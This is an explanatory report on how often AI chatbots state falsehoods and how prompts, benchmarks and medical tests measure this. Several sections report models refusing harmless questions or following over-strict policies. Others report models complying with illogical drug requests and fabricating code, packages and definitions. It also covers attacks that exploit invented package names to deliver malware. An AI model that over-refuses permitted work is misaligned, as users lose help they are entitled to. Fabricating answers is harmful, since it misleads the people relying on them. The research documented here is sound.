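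OpenAI doesn't explain why it gives no number. It tells the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and to weigh how unsure it is against the harm a wrong answer could cause. In its 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI gives a general reason for writing rules this way, which is that grey areas do not have "a single mechanical rule". It also notes that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. Any fixed number would be too strict for a pub quiz or too lax for a prescription. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the size of the penalty depends on what the model learned in training.

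The 2025 edition also tells the model to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. Under this default, a model trained to report calibrated confidence would have to replace "30 per cent" with "it might be", which loses much of the information.

### Short answers and confident users

Several experiments hold the model fixed and change only the wording of the request. In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, the AI testing company Giskard (2025) found that instructions to be brief made most of the models it tested less reliable, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the worst case, resistance to hallucination fell by 20 per cent. This is probably because correcting a mistake takes more words than going along with it. For example, a model asked to explain briefly why Japan won the Second World War has little room to say that Japan lost.

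Giskard also varied how sure the user sounded. When a user stated a dubious claim confidently or attributed it to an authority, models were up to 15 per cent worse at debunking it than when the user said they had heard it somewhere. Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models showed little of this effect. Both figures are worst cases, and the models date from early 2025. Still, an instruction to be brief is among the most ordinary in a system prompt, and few developers would expect it to affect accuracy.

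Models are similarly sensitive to the wording of programming requests. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 270 requests that nobody could fulfil to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some requests named software packages that do not exist, and others were for algorithms that are mathematically impossible. The models produced fabricated code in 54 per cent of cases and refused in 31 per cent. Fabrication was 21 percentage points more common when the request was phrased as routine work, such as a task from a team leader, than as a question.

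That gap may partly reflect the tasks themselves. Dasu and colleagues worded each request only one way, so they were comparing different requests, not different wordings of the same request. But they also found that the request mattered more than the model for this kind of error, explaining 34 per cent of the variation in outcomes compared with 15 per cent for the model.

### Instructions to be careful

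Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt's wording could reduce errors in a study of "adversarial hallucination attacks" on clinical models, published in *Communications Medicine*. They wrote 300 clinical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist, and asked six models to interpret them. With ordinary prompts, the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 66 per cent of responses on average. A prompt telling them to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered this to 44 per cent. GPT-4o improved most, from 53 to 23 per cent. Making the models always choose their most probable words did not help significantly.

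One added instruction made the model a third less likely to go along with an invented test. That is a worthwhile gain, but the model still did so nearly half the time. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from *AbstentionBench*, where a carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often but did not enable them to reason about uncertainty.

A model can also abstain because the prompt offers that option, rather than because it is uncertain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false. They then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5 per cent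 of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy dropping from 61.9 to 23.2 per cent on one of the two sets of problems.

Replacing "Unknown" with "I don't know" made no significant difference. More surprisingly, the models still often chose the third option when it was the irrelevant word "Cerulean", and one described it as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that models learn to imitate the surface pattern of abstention. A more charitable reading is possible, since a person offered "true", "false" or "Cerulean" might also guess that the odd word means "can't tell".

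The models were then asked again about the problems on which they had abstained, this time without the "Unknown" option. They got about 66 per cent right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had abstained on some problems they could solve. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third, and "Unknown" was an honest reply to the other two thirds. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, answering at 66 per cent accuracy raises the expected score when a mistake loses one point, but lowers it when a mistake loses three.

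Ling and colleagues also used a classifier to assess the models' written reasoning. It classified the reasoning as reaching the right answer in 40.6 per cent of abstentions and as wrong in 37.4 per cent, so this is weak evidence that the models could have answered correctly when they abstained.

Adding an "Unknown" option to multiple-choice medical exam questions had little effect. Accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 2.9 points, and the models chose "Unknown" at most 2.5 per cent of the time. A developer who lets a model abstain and then sees more "I don't know" answers therefore can't assume it is abstaining on the right questions, though these results don't suggest that allowing abstention would make a medical chatbot much worse.

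### Tylenol and acetaminophen

In the examples so far, it is often unclear whether the model knew enough to do better. A medical experiment by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), reported in *When helpfulness backfires* in *npj Digital Medicine*, removes most of this doubt. The researchers told models that Tylenol had turned out to have new side effects, and asked for a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead. The request makes no sense, because Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen (called paracetamol in Britain). The researchers used 50 such pairs of names, and the models could match the names when asked directly.

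GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading note every time. Llama3-8B did so in 94 per cent of cases, and Llama3-70B, the most resistant of the five models, did so in 42 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then added to the prompt that the models could reject the request. GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused more than 60 per cent of the time, while the Llama models barely changed. When the prompt also reminded the models to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94 per cent of the requests and gave the correct reason.

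Going from 0 to 94 per cent is an unusually large effect for two added instructions. The knowledge was already in the model, but the plain request did not get the model to use it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the starting rates probably overstate the problem today, and the mechanism matters more than the figures. A person who believes that Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs has no reason to add "you may refuse if this is illogical", so the developer would have to put it in the system prompt for every user.

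Training made the change more permanent. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B on a few hundred examples of illogical drug requests with suitable refusals. The models then refused 99 to 100 per cent of illogical requests, and the improvement carried over to subjects outside medicine. Scores on general tests hardly changed. These results are compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucination. The refusal examples taught the models to check facts they already had, which fine-tuning seems to teach well.

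### Rules that are too cautious

A chatbot that refuses everything would also have passed the Tylenol test. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to detect excessive refusal, using harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions, and a larger share when given its developer's original, cautious system prompt.

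Written medical policies can have the same effect. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew up five policies for protecting patients and tested small medical models against them. The first is that responses must not suggest dosages. A chatbot that followed this policy strictly would not give the person with the sore back a wrong dosage, but it also could not pass on the FDA's advice about aspirin, which consists of a 400 mg dose and two time intervals.

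The scoring also favors refusal, much as tests that ignore wrong answers favor guessing. A language model rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, where 1 is a strict refusal and 2 is a limited answer with warnings. Corbeil and colleagues count both as safe, and they ran *XSTest* separately to look for needless refusals. But a developer who tried only to lower the average harm score would end up with a model that declines to discuss insulin with a diabetic.

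OpenAI's 2025 edition handles one such case well. A user uploads a blurred photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI marks both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen as violations. The approved reply explains that the label is unreadable and asks for the name of the medicine.

It is hard to tell how common over-caution is now. In the programming study by Dasu and colleagues, when a request could be fulfilled, the models wrongly refused in only 1 of 1,547 responses. Those models err heavily towards compliance. But programming is not a sensitive subject, and models may well be more cautious about drugs.

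### The disappearing disclaimer

Medical disclaimers have become rare in the output of generative AI models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models the same medical questions and images. The share of language models' answers that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022 to 0.97 per cent in 2025. For models interpreting medical images, the share fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025.

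These figures may overstate how often models break the rule in OpenAI's 2025 edition that calls for a disclaimer on medical topics. Under that rule, a model can recommend qualified help instead of stating that it is not a professional, and OpenAI's own example answer about dizziness contains only the recommendation. A count of explicit "I am not a doctor" statements would miss that answer. OpenAI also relies on a general notice in ChatGPT to check important facts, which appears whatever the model writes.

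It is less clear how much safety has been lost with the disclaimers. A warning attached to every answer, like the forecaster's unvarying "30 per cent", doesn't help users find the errors. A caveat on only the doubtful answers would help more, but two thirds of the fabrications that Dasu and colleagues recorded had no caveat. In some of the others, the output included a warning that the requested item might not exist, followed by an invented code for it. The researchers rightly counted these as hallucinations.

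The loss of disclaimers matters more for users who take a fluent answer as a professional one, and even a routine reminder might help them. The study of disclaimers counted words in answers but did not measure what readers did next.

### Knowledge that an instruction can't supply

The programming study also distinguishes errors that models can avoid by reasoning from those they can't. When requests contradicted a theorem or themselves, fabrication fell from 84 per cent among models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32 per cent among those with at least 80 billion. It fell only from 88 to 61 per cent when requests named plausible packages or features that had never existed. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, invented an answer to all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

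Careful reading can reveal a contradiction in a request, but not whether a package called "dotenv-vault-lite" exists, which is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. Of the 17 models, 16 got it wrong, and one of those supplied installation steps, options and a security tip. The models caught 86 per cent of misspelled package names, so they were alert to requests that looked odd, but they had much less to go on when a false name looked normal. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking names against the official registries, whatever the size of the model.

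An instruction such as "refuse if the package does not exist" would face the same difficulty, because the model can follow it only if it has already learned whether the package exists. The Tylenol prompts worked as well as they did because the models had already learned that the two names refer to the same drug. When a model lacks the information it needs, an instruction can still make it abstain, provided it can detect the gap to some degree. An instruction can also tell it to look the fact up, as OpenAI tells its models to do when their confidence is low. Or the developer can put the fact in the system prompt.

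Written rules could not give a chatbot the right interval for coated aspirin, because the FDA did not have enough data to recommend one. The rule "Never guess about the timing of medicines" would stop the chatbot from inventing an interval, and "always give a specific time" would push it to invent one.

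## How often do current models state falsehoods?

In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7 per cent on a summarising test, according to a leaderboard run by the AI company Vectara and cited in The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. A month later, Google's more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 per cent on a test of factual recall, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

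The two tests measure different things, so the newer model was not a hundred times worse. Vectara's test gives the model a document and measures how often its summary contains something the document does not support. The recall test asks hard questions without supplying any source material, and its hallucination rate excludes every question the model answered correctly.

SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection from the question set in the scoring experiment described earlier, asks for short facts from memory. HalluHard uses whole conversations and lets the model search the web. No formula converts results from one test to another, so a hallucination rate means little unless the task and the denominator are given.

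### Recall without a search tool

The recall test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health, business and software engineering. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers every question once, without tools. A grading model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

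The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The AA hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable got about 12 questions in 100 wrong. It gave partial or no answers to another 9. Its AA hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is therefore 12 out of 21, or 57 per cent. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between 51 and 63 per cent.

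About one in eight of Fable's answers is false, not more than half, as "57 per cent" might suggest. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro's 88 per cent is less alarming than it looks, though the model still gave many wrong answers. Its net score of 13 is possible only if it got about 54 per cent of the questions right and 41 per cent wrong.

Gemini 4 Argon has one of the lowest AA hallucination rates on version 1.1, about 4 per cent, so it answers at most about 4 questions in 100 incorrectly, whatever its accuracy. If it got 48 per cent right, for example, it would be wrong on about 2 questions in 100 and leave about half unanswered or only partly answered.

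| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon, if it gets 48 right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Partial or unanswered | 9 | 50 |
| AA hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 87% | 96% |

Which model scores higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable leads Argon by 67 to 46 when a wrong answer loses one point, but trails by −29 to 30 when it loses nine. The two tie at a penalty of about three points, which corresponds to a correctness threshold of about 75 per cent. This assumes that neither model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

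Fable therefore suits people who will check its answers, such as a lawyer looking for a lead on a statute or a programmer about to run the code. Argon is cautious, so it suits uses where nobody will review the answers, provided the system can send unanswered questions to another source, such as a search tool or a pharmacist.

A low AA hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, 8 per cent. On the original version, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. Models that small can store few obscure facts, so they must be declining to answer most of the questions.

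The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. Suppose Fable learned the answer to one of the nine questions that it left blank or answered in part. It would then have 80 right answers and still 12 wrong ones, so its rate would rise from 57 to 60 per cent. Artificial Analysis also uses the result in an overall index of model ability, where accuracy has a weight of 10 per cent and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5 per cent. With those weights, learning the extra fact would slightly lower Fable's overall score. The share of all questions answered wrongly is a more useful figure for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

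### Documents, searches and pictures

Google DeepMind (2025) tested several of these tasks together in its FACTS suite. The suite's four parts cover recalling facts from memory, answering with the help of search, sticking to a supplied document, and answering questions about images. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the 15 models tested, at 68.8 per cent. Those results are a year old, and stronger models have come out since.

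The remaining 31 per cent are not all falsehoods, because a model can hedge instead of answering. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that the suite measures hedging separately, and suggests that a model that hedges more might serve journalists better than one that always answers. It also cautions that the memory part treats Wikipedia as the truth, and that Google's model leads a test that Google made.

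Accuracy was lowest on the image part, at below 50 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro made 55 per cent fewer errors than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the search part and 35 per cent fewer on the memory part. The comparison does not show whether the improvement on the search part came from better searching or better use of the results.

Vectara's summarising test is easier because the source document contains everything the model needs. In October 2025, Finix S1-32B, a specialised model from AntGroup, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 0.6 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash came second, yet The Day After AI reports that it trailed OpenAI's o4-mini in reasoning, mathematics and programming. So a model can summarise a text very accurately and still be mediocre at reasoning. The test also does not measure whether the document itself is true.

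### Terms that do not exist

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, ask models about things that do not exist, so any explanation is an invention and the tester does not need to know a right answer. They recombined pieces of real names into 62,411 plausible new ones. For instance, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

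Most of the 23 models tested were small open models, and the only commercial ones were four versions of Gemini. The wording of the question greatly affected the results. The table shows how often each Gemini model treated an invented term as real.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% | 22% | 31% |
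| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash usually denied that a term existed when asked directly, but explained its meaning four times in ten when the question assumed it did. The models in the Tylenol experiment had the same weakness. People rarely ask whether a disease exists before asking what it is, so the second column is probably closer to what they would encounter.

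The small models varied far more. Across the full set of names, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered 7.3 per cent of questions as if the thing named were real, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did so for 73.3 per cent. But the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their success came from abstaining more often in general. Bigger models did not reliably do better. When asked what an invented term meant, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters gave an explanation 51 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the version with 8 billion.

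Specialist training had mixed effects here too. On invented medical terms, MedGemma hallucinated in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for the general Gemma model of the same size. A medical version of Mistral hallucinated more often than the original, in 76 per cent of cases compared with 67 per cent.

Counting every explanation as a hallucination is sometimes harsh. For example, one of the "non-existent" terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model that explains the phrase that way is hardly making things up. Jung and Gonen searched the web and found that 4.6 per cent of the names they checked seemed to exist after all, but removing them did not change the findings.

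Their scoring can also be too lenient, because a reply counted as an abstention can still contain falsehoods. They read 64 such replies closely and found false or invented claims about a related subject in 11 of them. One reply contained a statement that the model knew of no "Delta Air train crash", followed by details of a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

A model's tendency to abstain on nonsense names correlated strongly with its tendency to abstain on rare real terms (0.78), and much less with its behaviour on common ones (0.31). The benchmark is therefore informative about how models handle questions on rare diseases and obscure statutes, where a layperson is unlikely to notice an invented answer. Web search often helps, according to Jung and Gonen, because a search that finds nothing gives the model a reason to abstain. It should help less when a rare real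 term returns a few poor matches.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, by name from public registries. A chatbot that writes a program may tell them to install a package that nobody has published. An attacker who registers the invented name can then put malicious code on the computer of anyone who follows the advice.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a large 2024 study of this problem on five newer models, using the same programming questions. The models produced 199,840 responses without looking anything up, and Churilov checked the names in them against the live registries.

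| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Responses with at least one invented package | Responses refused or without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last when the rate is a share of package mentions and first when it is a share of responses, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the questions. Both rankings are valid, so a programmer choosing a model would want to see all three columns.

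In the 2024 study, commercial models on average invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7 per cent. The new range of 3.6 to 5.0 per cent for commercial models is modestly lower, but much of the difference may come from better checking. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used the 2024 study's lists of package names and gave rates of 4.6 to 6.1 per cent for the same five models. The live check then lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The largest correction was for correct code in which a package's name differs from the name programmers use to load it. If the 2024 figures contain the same kind of mistake, commercial models may not have improved.

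The fall from 21.7 per cent for open models is too large for such corrections to explain. But the only open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, is large and capable. Churilov warns that smaller open models still in use may have rates like those of 2024.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models by registering a single name. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the packages, so researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the other names.

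### Which errors are nearly solved?

In *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues separated types of error by giving models small worlds in which a program has access to every fact. The three kinds of world are puzzles on a grid, chess positions, and long records of commands typed into a computer. The program marks the answers by fixed rules, so no grading model can introduce mistakes.

The strongest models rarely misread information shown to them directly. On the grid puzzles, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.4 per cent of questions about what it had just been shown, but on 25.3 per cent of questions about consequences, such as which squares a flood would cover next. In both chess and the computer records, it was wrong on only about 1 per cent of cause-and-effect questions.

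GPT-5.5's weak point on the computer records was questions that the record did not settle. It gave a definite answer in 23.1 per cent of cases where it should have answered that the record did not settle the question, as did OpenAI's older o3. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 39.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 almost never made this mistake on the much simpler grid puzzles, so gaps seem to be harder to spot in a long and messy text.

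If this carries over to health questions, a chatbot that has retrieved the FDA's consumer page on aspirin should rarely misread it. The page gives no times, and the greater risk is that the chatbot will miss this omission and supply a time itself.

Liu and colleagues also found that models relied too heavily on written statements. Several gave some weight to a signpost that contradicted what was visible on the grid. Supplying true text does not always make a model more accurate either. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error rate of 42.0 per cent with an accurate notice on display, compared with 28.4 per cent without it.

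### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models can write out long reasoning before they answer. On the chess questions, this reduced GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3 to 0.3 per cent. On the computer records, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell steadily with more reasoning, from 20.8 per cent to 13.8 at the highest setting. Liu and colleagues allowed the models far more text when they reasoned, so part of the gain may come from the larger allowance.

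On the grid puzzles about consequences, however, reasoning raised the error rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 20.1 to 25.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to invent a plausible intermediate step. GPT-5.5 was worse at recognising unanswerable questions about the computer records at the low, medium and highest reasoning settings than with no reasoning, and better only at the second-highest.

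Extra reasoning makes little difference to recall once a model is reasoning a lot. Moving Claude Fable 5.2 from its "high" setting to its maximum raised its accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 from 77 to 79 per cent and its net score from 64 to 67. On the original version, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at "high" and 43 at the next higher setting.

PhantomBench's results are less clear. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B explained the meaning of invented terms 55 per cent of the time with little reasoning and 41 per cent with a medium amount. But at the medium setting it often ran out of space before finishing, and Jung and Gonen counted only the finished answers.

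Longer reasoning therefore helps most when the answer follows from information the model already has. It does little to stop models from guessing, which fits the earlier finding from *AbstentionBench* that models trained to reason abstained less.

### Change since 2024

The original AA-Omniscience gives a year of comparable results. At its release in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI to their models' greater knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the top score to 13. In 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent right. In the last results before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a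 net score of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 41% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 67 |

On the same questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 41 to 24 per cent between two leading models less than a year apart. Memorisation could explain some of this drop, because Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the 6,000 questions. But if Gemini 3 Pro had memorised all 600 answers, its net score would have risen by only about 9 points, far less than the 30 points that separate it from Fable 5.1.

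The last row is not comparable with the other two because Artificial Analysis changed the questions. It removed those that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2's higher score probably reflects real progress. But it also corrected faulty questions, which could help the best models most.

Other comparisons show less progress. Commercial models invent software packages about as often as they did in 2024. In the cheaper Gemini Flash series, version 2.5 explained 33 per cent of invented terms as if they were real, compared with 37 per cent for version 3.5 and 42 per cent for version 3.6. The Gemini results cover only one series, and neither study included the strongest models of late 2026. Still, knowing more facts and recognising a false name appear to be separate abilities, and the evidence of progress is much stronger for knowing facts.

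### From test scores to everyday use

Automatic grading limits how precisely these tests can measure a small error rate. If a grading model marked 2 per cent of right answers as wrong, Fable's 12 wrong answers in 100 would become about 14, while Argon's 2 in the illustration above would become 3, an increase of half. The fewer errors a model makes, the more its measured error rate depends on the grader. Churilov's correction shows that this is a practical problem, since better checking removed about a fifth of the supposed hallucinations in the earlier versions.

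Jung and Gonen compared their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four people on 120 replies and found that its grades agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another. This suggests that the grader is generally reliable, but it was also one of the models being tested, and 120 replies are too few to rule out a slight bias towards models from its own family.

The choice of questions affects the measured error rate even more. If a model answers 100 of 1,000 test questions wrongly, its error rate is 10 per cent. If the testers then remove 500 questions that every good model, including this one, gets right, the rate doubles to 20 per cent, though the model has not changed. Testers have good reason to remove such questions, because they don't help testers tell which model is better. But the shorter test gives a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user will meet an error, even though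 it ranks models usefully.

The package study comes closest to everyday use, because about half of its questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. On those questions, the five models together invented 2.3 to 3.1 per cent of package mentions, depending on the group of questions, compared with 4.8 to 5.4 per cent on questions written by a language model. Churilov regards the lower figures as a minimum for real use, partly because the models may have seen the Stack Overflow questions in training.

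Ordinary questions are probably easier than those in AA-Omniscience, because people mostly ask about things that many others have written about. Many chatbots can also search the web, which the recall and package tests do not allow. Both differences should make everyday error rates lower than those in the tests.

Longer replies, however, are more likely to contain a falsehood. AA-Omniscience tests one fact at a time, while a chatbot's reply about a back injury might contain 30 separate claims. If each claim had a 1 per cent chance of being false, independently of the others, about 26 per cent of such replies would contain at least one falsehood. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share would probably be lower, but it could still be many times the rate for single claims. None of these tests measures this directly, which would require people to check every claim in a random sample of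 real conversations and report the results both per claim and per reply.

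## How often could their health answers cause harm?

Tests that count false statements give trivial and dangerous errors the same weight and miss omissions, so several research groups now grade health answers by the harm they could cause if someone acted on them.

### Advice on real consultations

The most detailed grading of this kind is NOHARM, a test that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) introduced in *First, do NOHARM* and revised in July 2026. They started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They used these to prepare ten cases in each of ten specialties, changing details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten alterations to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. This produced 1,000 variants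 in addition to the 100 original cases.

For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to hospital. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions, which gives 12,747 ratings. They used a scale from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Meaning | Error it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | Appropriate | Omission, with mild, moderate or severe potential harm |
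| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | Inappropriate | Commission, with mild, moderate or severe potential harm |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If they disagreed, it drops to a lower level. A grading program built on Google's Gemini models compares each free-text answer with the list of actions. Its grades matched physicians' grades about as closely as the physicians' grades matched one another.

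In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion more slowly, after preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but it reads like a careful plan and includes monitoring every 15 minutes.

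The main analysis covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9 per cent of cases for the best system and 24.6 per cent for the worst. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing for any patient could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

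The comparison with doing nothing also shows that a low overall rate of severe errors can hide a high rate of omissions in the cases where a critical action is needed. Doing nothing can produce only omissions, so about 37 per cent of cases must include an action that all three physicians considered critical. In the other 63 per cent, only a harmful recommendation could count as a severe error. If four fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out something critical in about 20 of every 37 cases where that was possible, or more than half.

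The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the company's own tool as the one that scored 2.9 per cent and ranks it first. But Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe error among the four, so the ranking is a weak reason to choose one over another. The clinical tools also beat the best general models on an overall score that combines correctness and completeness. Asking for a complete answer helped the general models and made the clinical tools worse, but the clinical tools still did better.

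Every model did worse when the irrelevant details changed, although the clinical tools declined less. This is a failure of reliability in the sense used earlier, since the right advice stayed the same. Real medical records are full of irrelevant details, such as old operations and discontinued drugs, and patients describing a problem at home will add plenty more.

"Potential for harm" means that experts judged a patient could come to harm if a doctor followed the answer exactly and added nothing. No patient received the advice, so these percentages are not rates of injury. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as real-world event rates, and several features of the test probably raise the figures. The grading program often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without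 being told. The researchers also looked for clinically significant cases, and the questions had already puzzled a primary care doctor.

The test may understate the risk for laypeople, though, who write their questions without expert help. Doctors wrote the original questions, knowing which facts a specialist would need, and the researchers filled in missing details.

### Doctors who use a chatbot

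Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six of the cases. For two cases, they could use only conventional resources, such as internet searches and reference works. For another two, they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for the remaining two they could use anything they liked, including AI products. The physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone.

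The improvement was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below many of the systems working alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case with the AI and often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's responses to them, so the plans and the responses were missing different things.

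The gap between doctors and machines may partly reflect writing habits. A language model can easily list a dozen actions, while a busy doctor may not write down a follow-up appointment that any colleague would take for granted. The same strict program graded both. Wu and colleagues accept that doctors may not regard every item of counselling as their job, although the instructions asked for comprehensive plans. Writing habits are less likely to explain the finding that AI helped doctors, because that finding compares doctors with doctors. But an AI system that prompts a doctor to write more would also raise the score, even if the doctor would have treated the patient the same way.

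### Laypeople with the same models

A doctor can judge a suggestion before acting on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested what happens when the user has no medical training. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the study as the largest of its kind.

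The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache during a night out. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

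| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

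When the models had the full scenario, they mentioned a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. In conversations with people, they did so 66 to 73 per cent of the time, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The success rate fell by at least another 34 points because people left the condition out of their final answers even after it had been mentioned.

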